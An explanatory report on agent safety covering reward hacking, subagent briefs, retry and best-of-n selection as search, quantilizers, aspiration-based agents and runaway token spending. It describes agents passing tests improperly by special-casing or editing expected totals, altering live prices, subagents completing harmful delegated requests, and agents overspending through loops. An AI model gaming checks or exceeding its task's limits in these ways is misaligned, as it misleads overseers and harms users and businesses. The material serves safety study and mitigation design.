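Marklund and colleagues proved that this can happen at any fixed degree of mixing, however slight, if *M* is large enough and ε small enough. They explain that a small mix-up is so harmful in environments where states with high reward are hard to revisit and the agent can frequently visit other states that have high value but rewards well below average. They also proved that a common method of learning rewards from human choices can replace the reward entirely with the value (β = 1). This happens if people choose between single steps with the future in mind while the method assumes that they consider only immediate reward.

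An earlier experiment with the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* shows a similar pattern. The agent had to climb a ladder on the way to a key, but its learned reward function gave it credit for climbing, and it stayed on the top rung. Marklund and colleagues also imagine an AI therapist that earns credit whenever a patient with obsessive compulsive disorder resists a compulsion for a minute. A cured patient would bring no more credit, so the AI might repeat the one-minute exercise indefinitely. But their theorem covers only the three-state example, and they expect their definition of mixing to be too strict for most real settings.

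Bounded tasks seem especially exposed to the first property. An agent can make a failing test pass only once, and the run then ends. If developers also reward every suspicious line the agent finds, it can keep collecting that reward as long as it doesn't finish. This danger applies to agents trained to maximise accumulated reward, but may not apply to a language model that simply reads a subgoal in its prompt. In 1999, Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell showed a safer way to reward progress, which doesn't change which policies are preferable.

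### What a written brief leaves out

A subagent may treat its subgoal as a means and still lack the knowledge to pursue it sensibly, because it usually sees only the parent's brief. Anthropic's *Subagents in the SDK*, a guide for developers, therefore advises including in the brief any file paths, error messages or decisions the subagent needs. *SemaClaw* (2026), which describes a system of personal AI agents, warns that a correct handover depends on how well the parent words the task, since no formal contract specifies it.

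Suppose the web shop's developer has told the main agent that only the basket test matters, that this is a two-minute job, that the tests must stay as they are, and that the price database is live. The main agent then starts a subagent with the brief "Find similar rounding errors and fix them," which includes none of these limits.

| What the main agent knows | What the subagent might do | What the parent could add |
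|---|---|---|
| Only the basket test matters | Rework every calculation in the shop | "Look only at code that affects the basket total" |
| It is a two-minute job | Keep searching until it has read every file | "Stop after ten turns and report what you have" |
| The tests must stay as they are | Change an expected total | "Report errors, but edit nothing" |
| The price database is live | Alter a real price | "Do not open the database" |

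Whether a subagent inherits a limit depends on where the developer put it. In Claude Code, a rule in the settings that blocks a command applies to the main agent and its subagents. Written project instructions reach most subagents, but not the built-in ones for exploring code and planning. A limit mentioned only in the conversation reaches a subagent only if the main agent includes it in the subagent's brief.

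Anthropic argues that most written rules needn't reach a subagent, because the main agent still has them when it reads the results. This reasoning holds for limits on what the final answer may contain, but not for limits on effort or means. The main agent can ignore a bad report, but it can't recover the money spent on it or undo a customer's purchase at the wrong price.

Experiments with harmful tasks suggest that a model can miss a lot when it sees only the steps. In *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety*, Ding, Zhai and colleagues (2026) tested agents that operate a desktop computer. The users' instructions were harmless, but the environment contained hazards such as a phishing email that asks the reader to run a script. In a subset of 43 tasks, Claude 4.5 Sonnet caused harm in 12 when given the original instruction and in 34 when given the same job as a list of subtasks written by another model.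 The researchers also had Claude infer the user's purpose from the subtasks and a screenshot, and the instructions it reconstructed led to harm in 37. A parent agent therefore can't count on a subagent to infer the wider task.

Ding and colleagues chose these 43 tasks because the model refused them when acting alone but not when acting as a subagent, so the figures don't show how common the problem is. In a separate test on 80 tasks, larger subtasks helped the parent notice danger. It refused 5 tasks when it had to divide the work into two-step pieces and 15 when it delegated the whole task at once.

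Ying, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Delegated Misalignment*, gave six models 49 openly harmful requests, first directly and then through a parent agent that could delegate to a subagent. The subagent saw only the parent's instruction. DeepSeek-V3.2 fully carried out 31% of the requests when it worked alone. With delegation, its subagent fully carried out the parent's instructions for 78% of the requests. Some of that rise may be harmless, because the parent had removed the harmful purpose from about 24% of the requests. Even if the subagent completed all of those, it also completed at least 53% of the requests with the harmful purpose still in them. Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate fell from 20% to 4% with delegation, mostly because the parent refused. The parents were also under instructions that pressured them to perform, so delegation may not account for the whole difference.

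Users seldom report handovers as the problem. In *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), a study of failures that users described, 7.5% of reports concerned agents that exceeded the task's scope, and only 0.6% concerned improper delegation, such as needless subagents or excessive permissions. But users mostly see the final result, and may not know when a poor brief caused an agent to exceed its scope.

Subagents can also fail to pass information back to the parent agent. *Lost in Delegation* (2026) describes a subagent that couldn't open a World Bank page because the site blocked automated visitors. It didn't report this, so the parent kept sending requests that failed for the same reason. If the parent had asked the subagent to report failures as well as findings, the search could have ended after the first attempt.

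Several systems now prescribe what a brief must contain. *MS-Eval* (2026), a test of delegation, requires every brief to be self-contained. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* tells users to specify the exact question, the permitted sources and tools, the form of the answer, the criteria for success, and when to stop and report uncertainty. It also advises them never to delegate "fix everything". The template in *AOrchestra* includes the user's original question beside the subtask, which is a simple way to point back to the main goal.

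A parent can go further and pass on everything, as when Claude Code starts a "fork", a subagent that inherits the whole conversation. This comes close to Demski and Garrabrant's second house-building system, but the fork inherits the parent's mistakes as well as its limits. In *The Delegation Danger Band*, Hu (2026) found that full inheritance harmed some smaller models when the conversation contained a conclusion that the parent had since abandoned. The subagent acted on the old conclusion even though it also had the evidence against it.

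A subagent can't apply some limits even when its parent repeats them. *SARC* (2026), a proposed framework for governing agents, gives the example of a rule based on a client's appetite for risk. A subagent that knows only how to call a tool can't apply this rule, so an agent or program with the necessary information has to check it. The rule "Don't spend more than this fix is worth" for the basket test is similar, because a subagent can count its own turns but doesn't know how much the other subagents have already used.

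## Retrying and selecting as search, and how to soften it

A subagent's output depends on more than a good brief, because the scaffold may run the subagent many times and keep only the attempts that pass a check. Even if the model's tendencies are the same on every attempt, the attempts that pass may be quite unlike its usual behaviour.

### Retrying until a check passes

Take the basket test again, and suppose the scaffold throws away each failed attempt and starts afresh. An attempt can pass properly, by fixing the rounding. It can also pass improperly, for example with a special case for this one basket. Let p_proper and p_improper be the probabilities of these two results. The loop discards every failure, so the chance that it ends with an improper solution is

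p_improper / (p_improper + p_proper).

The retry loop samples from the model's usual behaviour, conditional on passing the check. This makes it a search, even if each attempt is independent of the earlier ones.

Suppose, for illustration, that an attempt passes properly with probability 0.2 and improperly with probability 0.001. The loop then needs about five attempts on average, and about 0.5% of its solutions are improper. The version with the mistyped total has no proper solution. Each attempt still has a 0.001 probability of passing improperly, but now every solution that passes is improper. The chance of getting one within *N* attempts is 1 − 0.999ᴺ, which is about 1% for 10 attempts and 63% for 1,000. A cap on attempts therefore limits the chance of an improper solution as well as the cost.

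These figures assume that every attempt has the same probabilities, whatever happened earlier. If attempts depend on each other, the risk can be higher or lower. Suppose only one task in a hundred leads the model to cheat at all, and it then cheats in a tenth of its attempts. The average is still 0.001 per attempt, but 1,000 attempts now produce an improper pass only 1% of the time. The risk rises if the model sees its failures and concludes that honest methods don't work. If each failure doubled the chance of cheating, starting from 0.001, the loop would reach an improper pass within ten attempts 72% of the time.

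Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured how often wrong solutions pass real tests. They had models write at least 200 solutions to each task in a set of short programming tasks, then ran the solutions that passed the original tests against a larger, hidden set of tests. A larger share of the weaker models' passing solutions were wrong. More attempts can't reduce that share, so many of the weaker models could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited retries.

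The share of wrong solutions also rose with the number of attempts. Models solved the easy tasks within a few tries, and on the hard tasks that remained, a wrong solution was more likely to be the first to pass. Assuming a wrong solution does four times as much harm as a right one does good, the best cap was five attempts or fewer for all four models in that comparison, even with free computing. The wrong solutions that Stroebl and colleagues inspected look like ordinary mistakes. One function converted decimals to whole numbers and passed because the basic tests contained only whole numbers.

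Stroebl and colleagues weren't sure whether a check ever rejects every correct solution in practice. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026) suggests that it happens. An audit of its test suite for coding agents found 28 defects in the checks. Of these, 24 caused a check to wrongly reject work, and two caused it to accept incorrect work. Some checks had thresholds that no solution could reach. In all but one case, the researchers had first blamed the model. A developer can guard against wrongful rejections by running a known correct solution through a check before asking an agent to pass it.

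### Keeping the best of several attempts

In best-of-*n* selection, the scaffold draws *n* candidates, scores them and keeps the one with the highest score. An outcome can be selected only if it appears among the *n* draws, so selection makes it at most *n* times more likely than it is in a single draw. If an improper fix has a probability of 0.001 in a single draw and always scores highest, best-of-20 selection returns it about 2% of the time.

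Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy*, give the exact probability of each outcome. If no two outcomes share a score, an outcome with score *s* wins with probability

P(score ≤ *s*)ⁿ − P(score < *s*)ⁿ.

When each single outcome is very unlikely, picking the highest-scoring of *n* draws multiplies an outcome's probability by about *nF*ⁿ⁻¹, where *F* is the chance that a fresh draw scores no higher than that outcome. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) derives this form. With *n* = 20, the factor is 20 at the top of the ranking and about 0.00004 in the middle, so the search favours extreme behaviour and almost eliminates average behaviour.

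The effects of nested selection multiply. Suppose each subagent keeps the best of ten drafts, a parent keeps the best of ten subagents' results, and a grandparent keeps the best of ten parents' results. Each layer can make an outcome at most ten times as likely as the layer below did, so all three can make it up to 1,000 times as likely. In general, *k* nested layers that each keep the best of *n* results give a factor of at most *nᵏ*. They also need *nᵏ* drafts, so stronger selection takes more computation.

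Selecting from more candidates raises the winner's score but does not always improve its true quality. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, compare this problem to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has often overestimated what the item is worth. As the number of candidates *n* grows, the winner is more likely to be one whose score overstates its quality. They proved that, under common conditions, true quality either moves in one direction as *n* grows or reverses exactly once. In the usual harmful case, it rises and then falls.

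Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, show why there is a peak. They measure how often a judge would prefer the selected answer to a fresh one. Their bound on the shortfall from an ideal method has one part that shrinks as *n* grows, because more draws find better answers, and another that grows roughly as *n* times the scorer's error rate on ordinary answers. They prove that with a well-chosen *n*, best-of-*n* is close to the best that any method can do by drawing and scoring candidates.

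### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at MIRI, proposed the quantilizer as a way to select without pushing towards the extreme. It picks a random action from the top fraction *q* of a trusted source distribution γ, sorted by expected utility (MIRI, *New paper*, 2015). The source might contain what human developers do when asked to fix a test, weighted by how often they do it. With *q* = 1 the quantilizer imitates the source, and as *q* approaches 0 it becomes a maximiser. It is easy to build a rough 0.1-quantilizer by drawing 100 candidates from the source, ranking them, and choosing one of the top ten at random.

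The guarantee takes two lines to derive. The actions in the top fraction have a total probability of *q* under the source. Choosing only among them, in the same proportions, means dividing each one's probability by *q* and giving all other actions a probability of zero. So for every action *a*,

*Q*(*a*) ≤ γ(*a*)/*q*.

Now let *c*(*a*) be the harm that the action does, which may be zero but not negative. Multiplying by *c*(*a*) and adding up over all actions gives

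E[*c* | quantilizer] ≤ E[*c* | source]/*q*.

The bound holds even if nobody knows what *c* is, so it applies to harms that the designer forgot to mention, as long as they are rare or mild in the source.

Suppose one developer in a thousand would make the basket test pass by changing a price in the live database, which would cost the shop £5,000. An action drawn at random from the source then has an expected harm of £5. A 0.1-quantilizer has an expected harm of at most £50, even if its utility function ranks the price change above everything else. A maximiser with that utility function would always change the price, so its expected harm is £5,000.

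Quantilizing also gets the most expected utility of any strategy with this kind of guarantee. If no action's probability may rise by more than a factor of 1/*q*, expected utility is highest when the top-ranked actions get the full increase, in order, until the probabilities sum to 1, which is what a quantilizer does.

A retry loop with independent attempts is a quantilizer whose utility is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. Its *q* is the probability that an attempt passes, which nobody chose. On the ordinary basket test *q* is 0.201, so the loop makes any outcome at most five times more likely. With the mistyped total, *q* falls to 0.001 and the limit rises to 1,000 times. A designer can prevent this increase by setting *q* directly, but the loop will then sometimes return a candidate that fails.

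Sriraman and Block proposed the same rule for language models without using its name. Their variant of best-of-*n* draws *N* candidates and picks at random from the top *N*/*M*, which corresponds to *q* = 1/*M*. The harmful part of their bound grows with *M* instead of *N*, so extra draws no longer weaken the guarantee. They expect ordinary best-of-*n* to remain the usual choice where this guarantee isn't required, because *M* also needs tuning.

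A satisficer may accept a plan to build a maximiser. A quantilizer does so at most 1/*q* times as often as its source, a bound described on LessWrong as the key idea in the proposal. But Demski and Garrabrant's *Embedded Agency* (2019) points out that a quantilizer has no special reason to keep quantilizing when it improves itself or builds new agents. The bound also helps only if the source rarely builds optimisers, but programmers often write small ones, such as scripts that try many variants of a function.

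### A chain of choices

An agent rarely makes a single choice. Suppose it takes ten steps and quantilizes each of them with *q* = 0.1. Every step can make its action up to ten times likelier, so a particular sequence of ten actions can become

10 × 10 × … × 10 = 10¹⁰

times likelier than under the source. A sequence that the source would produce once in ten billion runs could become certain. If the agent instead drafts whole ten-step plans and quantilizes once among them, the factor is ten.

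Keeping the best of ten drafts at each of ten steps takes 100 drafted steps, and so does keeping the best of ten complete runs. Both methods use about the same number of tokens, so a token cap would limit them about equally, but the worst-case factor is ten billion for the first and ten for the second.

Ten billion is an upper bound, and it matters only when the harm comes from a combination of steps. If the total harm is the sum of the harms from each step, the expected total is still at most ten times that of the source. Deleting ten files might fit this description if each file matters independently, but it does not fit a series of edits that are harmless one at a time and together remove every check on a price. Vanessa Kosoy's *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* (2018) builds on a similar assumption of independent harms and gives an efficient algorithm for choosing a whole policy.

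Without such an assumption, the agent has to compare whole plans. That is difficult when later steps depend on what earlier ones reveal, because each plan must then say what to do in every situation. SatisfIA, a research project on agents that don't maximise, notes that the number of such plans grows exponentially with the number of situations. A coding agent can partly avoid the problem by making complete attempts in separate copies of the code and quantilizing among the finished results. An agent that sends emails or moves money can't do this, because it can't discard the effects of the attempts it doesn't choose.

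### Objections to quantilizers

*Embedded Agency* raises the question of where a trusted source would come from. Human behaviour is the usual answer, but records of it are limited and a model trained to imitate it may do so badly. For a coding agent, the easiest source to obtain is the model's own usual behaviour, but if the model cheats in 5% of its attempts and cheating scores highest, a 0.05-quantilizer cheats every time. Treating all possible actions as equally likely doesn't avoid the problem, because the average possible action isn't necessarily safe. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) includes quantilizing over such a uniform source among the decision rules it analyses.

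The bound may also be too weak for catastrophes. If ordinary conduct leads to disaster once in a million decisions, a 0.01-quantilizer may cause one in every 10,000. A company whose agents make 10,000 decisions a day could then expect a disaster daily. Removing known dangerous actions from the source before quantilizing, for example by taking away the database password, partly fixes this. The guarantee then has to cover only the dangers that nobody listed. MIRI adds that quantilizers do poorly when ordinary actions tend to have very good or very bad results, because the expected harm from the source is then already large.

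Restraint also reduces performance. According to LessWrong, a quantilizer will probably not achieve a good long-term outcome that is very unlikely in the normal course of events. Lowering *q* recovers some of the lost performance, but *Embedded Agency* warns that designers who keep lowering it may seem to be improving the system while they raise the risk, until it fails, possibly suddenly.

There is some theory and a little evidence about these trade-offs. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017), by Tom Everitt and colleagues, analyses agents in a world where a few states report a falsely high reward. The quantilizing agent visits every state, then picks at random among those with high reported rewards and stays there. Its average loss approaches zero when a small enough fraction of states are corrupted. But because the agent must first visit every state, this result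 doesn't help if a single visit can do the damage.

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, tested quantilizers on three games with misleading scores. In *Video Pinball*, a player can trap the ball between two bumpers and score indefinitely. In all three games, quantilizers trained on recorded human play achieved more of the true goal than agents that maximised the score. A 0.01-quantilizer also clearly beat plain imitation in one game, where the task was to make a simulated one-legged robot hop forward, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two, including *Video Pinball*.

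That result is awkward because *Video Pinball* was the only one of the three games for which the theory offered a guarantee. Carey shows that the guarantee requires an upper limit on how much true performance can exceed the score. A score that leaves out penalties meets this requirement, but one that leaves out unlimited benefits doesn't. Carey also notes that the quantilizers in the experiments were networks trained on a finite set of recordings, so they only approximated the distribution that the theorem describes.

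### Matching the search to the reliability of the goal

If people have measured how far the score overstates true quality on ordinary outputs, a designer can use those measurements to work out how much selection is acceptable, and so set *q* without guessing.

Suppose that scores from the source are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and that they overstate true quality by ε on average. The top fraction *q* has an average score of 1 − *q*/2. The overstatement is a kind of cost, so quantilizing can raise its average to ε/*q* at most. True quality is therefore at least

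1 − *q*/2 − ε/*q*

on average. This is largest when *q* = √(2ε). For ε = 0.005, the best value is 0.1:

| *q* | Average score | Largest average overstatement | Guaranteed true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.005 | 0.495 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.01 | 0.74 |
| 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.90 |
| 0.01 | 0.995 | 0.5 | 0.495 |

A 0.01-quantilizer scores almost perfectly here but guarantees no more than plain imitation. A score a hundred times more accurate would justify *q* = 0.01 and guarantee 0.99. If ε reached 0.5, the best choice under the formula would be not to select at all.

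Khalaf and colleagues pursue a similar aim with HedgeTune, a method for finding the amount of selection that maximises true quality. It can tune, among other procedures, a softer version of best-of-*n* that picks candidates at random but favours those with higher scores. Tuning can perform better than relying on a worst-case guarantee, because scores often overstate quality by less than the bound allows.

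Either way, people have to check a sample of outputs against what they really want, and the sample must resemble the agent's future work. A value of ε measured on one-line bug fixes is of little use for a database migration. A developer in a hurry may also find the cautious settings too restrictive, and can simply lower *q*.

### Target ranges for subtasks

A quantilizer still ranks more utility above less. Jobst Heitzig and other members of SatisfIA abandon that ranking. They give the agent an "aspiration", a target value or range for some quantity, and going above it is as much a failure as falling below it. A satisficer, in contrast, has only a lower limit.

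Dima, Fischer and colleagues (2024) observe in *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* that such targets arise naturally from subtasks. Even when the overall goal is to maximise something, an agent's top level can choose subtasks and give a lower level a set of acceptable results for each. For example, the part of a house-building agent that designs the stairs might receive acceptable ranges for price and floor area. Once its plan falls within both, it has no reason to keep improving the stairs.

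SatisfIA explains its basic algorithm with an agent that shops for apples. The agent can stay at home, walk to the market, or take public transport. Walking always gets it there before closing time, while public transport does so with probability 2/3. At the market it can buy one or two packs of three apples. Suppose its target is to bring home three apples on average.

The agent first works backwards to find the averages that each action could lead to. From the market it can achieve anything from 3 to 6, by choosing between one and two packs at random. Walking has the same range. Public transport has two thirds of it, from 2 to 4, and staying at home yields 0. The target of 3 is within reach by either route, so the agent may choose freely between them. Suppose it takes public transport and arrives in time. Its target was halfway along the range from 2 to 4, so it moves the target to the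 halfway point of the market's range, which is 4.5. It then takes one step of the algorithm:

1. For each action, it finds the achievable average closest to the target. This is 3 for one pack and 6 for two.
2. It selects one action at or below the target and one at or above it.
3. It calculates the probabilities that make the mixture equal the target. Here they are ½ and ½, since ½ × 3 + ½ × 6 = 4.5.
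4. It draws an action with those probabilities, carries it out and rescales the target for the new situation.

Over many trips the agent brings home an average of ⅔ × 4.5 = 3 apples, as intended. But on any one trip it is equally likely to return with none, three or six. An agent that walked and bought one pack would return with three every time.

The choice among acceptable actions therefore matters. SatisfIA gives the example of an agent that must restore the Earth's average temperature to its pre-industrial level. A crude algorithm could meet the target on average by randomising between an ice age and a runaway greenhouse effect. Maximising usually leaves one best policy, while a target leaves many acceptable ones, and the project aims to use this freedom for safety. The agent could prefer actions that have predictable results, have few side effects or closely resemble a default policy.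 Dima and colleagues advise against maximising these criteria too, and suggest choosing at random, with safer actions more likely.

Their version handles several quantities at once, such as a total of ten apples and oranges for at most €1 each. The target is then a region, and the algorithm shifts and shrinks copies of it to fit what each action can achieve. They proved that the expected totals fall within the region if this is achievable, the agent's model of the world is correct, and the world has finitely many states and never returns to an earlier one.

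The quantities can be probabilities too. Mickey could ask for a full cauldron with a probability between 0.95 and 0.99, and a flooded workshop with a probability below 0.01. The broomstick would then have no reason to keep adding checks, since greater certainty would take it out of the range. But if every way of filling the cauldron were 99.9% reliable, the broomstick would sometimes have to fail on purpose to stay within the upper limit.

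The tests so far concern computation more than safety. In randomly generated environments with two actions per step, Dima and colleagues found that the work needed to prepare the algorithm seemed proportional to the number of quantities. They also report preliminary signs that an agent with a single quantity can learn the necessary values by trial and error.

Applying the method to current agents would be harder. SatisfIA assumes that programmers write the decision algorithm by hand and keep it separate from the agent's model of the world, which rules out a single neural network that does both. A parent agent can still tell a subagent to report two to five rounding errors and use between five and ten turns, but the language model then interprets those ranges in its own way and the theorem doesn't apply. The scaffold could run the four steps itself on actions the model proposes, but it would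 need a reliable estimate of each action's results. When the agent is changing unfamiliar code, those results are often what it is trying to find out.

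## Loops and subagents that consume without limit

An agent can use far more resources than its task justifies even when each loop inside it has a sensible limit, because the limits of nested loops multiply.

### How attempts and agents multiply

Suppose the basket test fetches its discount rate from a server that the company has switched off. The function that sends the request makes up to four attempts. The tool that calls the function also tries up to four times, and so does the agent that calls the tool. Each layer's limit is only four, but together they send 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 requests to the dead server. In general, *k* nested layers with *r* attempts each can make *rᵏ* calls.

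The number of requests reaches the full product only when the fault persists. If each request failed independently with a probability of 0.2, the innermost layer would send 1 + 0.2 + 0.04 + 0.008 = 1.248 requests on average. The outer layers would rarely retry, because the probability of four failures in a row is 0.0016. A developer who tests the agent against occasional faults will therefore see few extra requests.

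The amount of work a retry repeats also matters. *Retry Budgets for LLM Agents* (Pan, 2026) describes a three-step agent whose bill doubled because 20% of its tool calls were quietly retrying, each time with the full prompt history. Repeating only the failed calls would add about 25% more calls. But if the scaffold reruns all three steps whenever one fails, a run succeeds with probability 0.8³ = 0.512, and the agent needs about 1.95 runs per task on average.

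Subagents multiply in the same way. If an agent starts five subagents, each of them starts five, and each of those starts five more, the total is 1 + 5 + 25 + 125 = 156 agents. A fourth layer would bring the total to 781. If each of the 156 agents requests the discount rate once, through the same three layers of retries, the server receives 9,984 requests.

The conversation itself adds a third kind of growth, because each turn resends everything before it. In the earlier example, a conversation that began with 10,000 tokens and gained 2,000 per turn took 10.9 million input tokens over 100 turns. Over 200 turns it takes 41.8 million, nearly four times as many, because the total rises roughly with the square of the number of turns. Splunk's *The Hidden Cost of Agentic AI* describes this as paying for the same history 20 times by step 20. Only the opening text has been sent 20 times by then,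 but the average across the whole history is still about half that.

The context window eventually limits this growth. The example conversation fills a 200,000-token window at its 96th turn. The scaffold then has to shorten the conversation, and from that point the total rises roughly in proportion to the number of turns.

Subagents can also reduce the number of tokens a long task uses, because each one starts a fresh conversation. One agent that works for 200 turns reads 41.8 million tokens, whereas four subagents that work for 50 turns each read 11.8 million in total. Willison considers these separate contexts the main benefit of subagents. Delegation saves tokens when it divides a fixed amount of work, but an agent wastes them if it keeps starting subagents for work that one subagent could have done.

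### A catalogue of overruns

*Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) catalogues 63 confirmed cases in which agents overspent. Khan, an independent researcher, searched the reported issues of 21 open-source agent projects on GitHub, a code-sharing site, for terms like "infinite loop", "runaway" and "token limit". Each project had at least 1,000 stars, which users give to projects they like, and either offered a budget setting or had a reported issue about overspending. Of 167 candidates, Khan kept 110 in the catalogue because they reported a loss or a multiplied token count, described a specific mechanism, or included a maintainer's acknowledgement of the wider problem.

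In 63 of these 110 entries, a user reported an overrun with reproducible symptoms. Of the other 47, which are supplementary, 28 are cases where a maintainer acknowledged that the framework's budget control was missing or broken, 14 are requests for such a control, and five are borderline. The entries run from 2023 to April 2026, and almost half (52) date from 2025. Khan doesn't conclude from this that overruns are becoming more common, since the number of agent projects grew over the same period.

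Khan sorted all 110 entries by mechanism:

| Mechanism | Entries | Frameworks |
|---|---|---|
| Retry loops | 27 | 12 |
| Poor visibility of costs | 22 | 9 |
| Growth of the context | 13 | 7 |
| Storage costs that multiply | 13 | 5 |
| Missing or broken budget control | 12 | 6 |
| Fan-out through delegation | 11 | 6 |
| Settings that never reach the model provider | 6 | 3 |
| Images and other media that inflate costs | 6 | 2 |

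These counts include the supplementary entries, so they don't show that retry loops caused 27 of the 63 confirmed overruns. Some entries don't involve a long loop. In one, a single image encoded as text produced an input of 254,201 tokens, about 31 times the model's limit. In another, a component of the Mastra framework that uses a model to observe the agent's work sent up to 2 million tokens in one call. A cap on the number of turns would not have prevented either.

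A second rater, Zahid Hussain, labelled the entries without seeing Khan's labels. Khan reports their agreement as Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Kappa was 0.837 when the raters chose between four labels: fixed bug, unfixed bug, maintainer's comment and feature request. For the eight mechanisms it was only 0.44. The raters agreed fairly well on poor visibility of costs (0.78) and on media (0.65), but the other groups overlapped. Khan notes that retry loops and fan-outs are hard to distinguish, so the counts of 27 and 11 could easily shift. Khan also states in one passage that nobody independently re-coded the mechanisms, which contradicts the agreement reported for them.

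Even the high figure doesn't confirm the count of 63. The two bug labels together cover 82 entries, and Khan concedes that no single column in the published data separates the confirmed incidents from the rest. Khan grouped the 63 using evidence that others can look up.

The catalogue can't show how often agents overspend, because Khan searched for failures in projects that already showed signs of them. Khan claims only that the problem recurs across independently developed projects. A further check of 20 popular agent projects, chosen without filtering for budget problems, supports this claim, with qualifying issues found in 12. Only one person coded that sample, often from a title and a first comment. Even in an affected project, the problem may occur in very few runs.

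Khan also found no case in which something stopped an overrun before any user had paid for it. But Khan searched through complaints, and a user whose spending cap worked has little reason to file one, so the search would mostly miss cases where a safeguard succeeded.

### The $47,000 story

The largest loss in Khan's catalogue, reported by one user, is about $2,150 (€2,000), which is most of the catalogue's monetary total. *Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) opens with a much larger and more famous loss. Two of the four agents in a research system got stuck in a loop of clarification requests, which ran for eleven days before anyone noticed and cost $47,000.

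Their only reference for this is an article on the news site TechStartups, credited to the engineer Teja Kusireddy. ZenML's *Production Deployment Challenges and Infrastructure Gaps for Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2025) traces the story to a post by GetOnStack, a company that was developing a platform to prevent such failures. ZenML warns that the post is promotional and that nobody has independently validated the company's claims about its product.

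The figures don't add up either. The weekly bills in the story are $127, $891, $6,240 and $18,400, which total $25,658, not $47,000. In *The AI Agent That Cost $47,000 While Everyone Thought It Was Working*, Okodi attributes the difference to infrastructure and computing costs that the original report did not itemise. But Okodi, who was also building a monitoring product, admits to reconstructing the details of the loop from how such systems typically fail. Neither retelling reproduces an invoice or a log. The story is therefore poor evidence that these two agents got stuck in a loop, or that it cost $47,000, although two agents could certainly get stuck this way.

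### Four overruns, step by step

The better-documented cases are smaller. One entry in Khan's catalogue describes a loop in LangGraph, a framework for building agents. The model requests a tool, which returns an error. The scaffold adds the error to the conversation and calls the model again, and the model requests the same tool. Khan's reproduction made eight model calls and cost $0.0054. At that price per call, it would take about three million calls to match the $2,150 loss. In practice it would take fewer, because every error makes the conversation longer and the next call more expensive.

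Two further entries concern Claude Code. To keep a long conversation manageable, the scaffold can compact it near the limit of the context window by replacing the older part with a summary. Users seldom think about this part of the agent, but in both entries compaction went into a loop and became a source of consumption itself. One user spent $235 in four days. The discussion of the second entry refers to at least ten similar reports from August to December 2025.

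The fan-out case is subtler, because every subagent checks the budget and the group still exceeds it. Khan reproduced it with three subagents that shared a budget of 60 units, each unit being a thousandth of a cent. Every subagent estimated that its call would cost 31 units, though the real cost was 23. If they had worked one after another, the first two would have spent 46 units and the third would have found too little left. But they ran at the same time:

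1. The first subagent checks the budget, finds 60 units and calls the model.
2. While it waits for the answer, the second checks the budget. Nobody has recorded any spending yet, so it also finds 60 units and calls the model.
3. The third does the same.
4. The answers arrive, each subagent records 23 units, and the total is 69.

The group overspent in all 30 trials. Khan ran the model at its most deterministic setting, so the trials demonstrate the mechanism once and don't measure how often it occurs. The overrun was small, at nine units, but it would grow with the number of subagents. If fifty started together, each would find 60 units available, and they would spend 1,150 in total, about 19 times the budget. A programmer can prevent this by making each subagent reserve its share before it calls the model.

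None of these overruns requires a model with ambitious goals. The LangGraph loop needs only a model that retries after an error, which is usually what people want. The shared budget failed because of the order in which ordinary software read and wrote a number. Arbital's broomstick, by contrast, keeps working after its cauldron is full because it can always become a little more certain that it is full. The LangGraph agent keeps working because its tool never succeeds, and it could stop as soon as the tool did. A working stop condition would therefore solve the LangGraph problem, while the broomstick needs a different goal. Khan's entries document missing stop conditions but give very little evidence about whether language models maximise anything.

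In the fourth case, a model has to judge when work is good enough. Ye and Tan gave agents 24 tasks that involved writing urgent messages in a crisis. One agent without limits kept evaluating its work and never submitted a message. With a quality threshold of 0.80 and a limit on rounds, the agent completed the same task. Ye and Tan added the threshold and the round limit together, so the result doesn't show which one ended the loop.

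### Typical runs and expensive ones

Ye and Tan also measured how limits affect a more common loop, in which one agent writes code and another tests it and asks for revisions. They ran the loop on 70 programming problems twice. In the unlimited version, the agents had no token cap, although the scaffold stopped them after six rounds. In the limited version, they had at most 50,000 tokens and three rounds, and their prompts showed how much they had used.

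| Average per problem | Without limits | With limits |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 34,606 | 3,461 |
| Model calls | 9.0 | 4.5 |
| Problems solved | 60.0% | 52.9% |

Without limits, token use varied widely between runs. The standard deviation was about 73,000 tokens, more than twice the average, so a few very large runs must account for much of the consumption. With limits, the standard deviation was about 3,200 tokens.

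The token cap itself did not produce the saving, because the spread is so small that none of the 70 limited runs can have reached 50,000 tokens. Halving the number of calls explains only part of the difference, since the average call also shrank from roughly 3,800 tokens to 800. The likely causes are the lower limit on rounds, which keeps conversations short, and the prompts, which may have led the agents to write less. The experiment changed all of these together, so it can't separate their effects.

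The limits may also have kept the agents from solving some problems. The agents solved 37 of the 70 problems with the limits and 42 without them. The difference is not statistically significant (*p* = 0.13), but the sample is too small to rule out a real loss, and a developer may be willing to pay for 31,000 extra tokens if that fixes a bug.

### Fifty subagents for a simple query

A retry loop wastes money by repeating something that has failed, but an agent can also start too much work at the outset. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (June 2025) describes a lead agent that plans research and starts subagents to search in parallel. According to a passage Willison quotes, early versions of the system started 50 subagents for simple queries and searched the web endlessly for sources that didn't exist.

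The search for nonexistent sources resembles the basket test with the mistyped total. In both, the condition for success can never be met, but no failed attempt proves that the next one will fail too. The lead agent that started 50 subagents made a different error. It misjudged how much effort the query needed, since a single agent could have found the answer.

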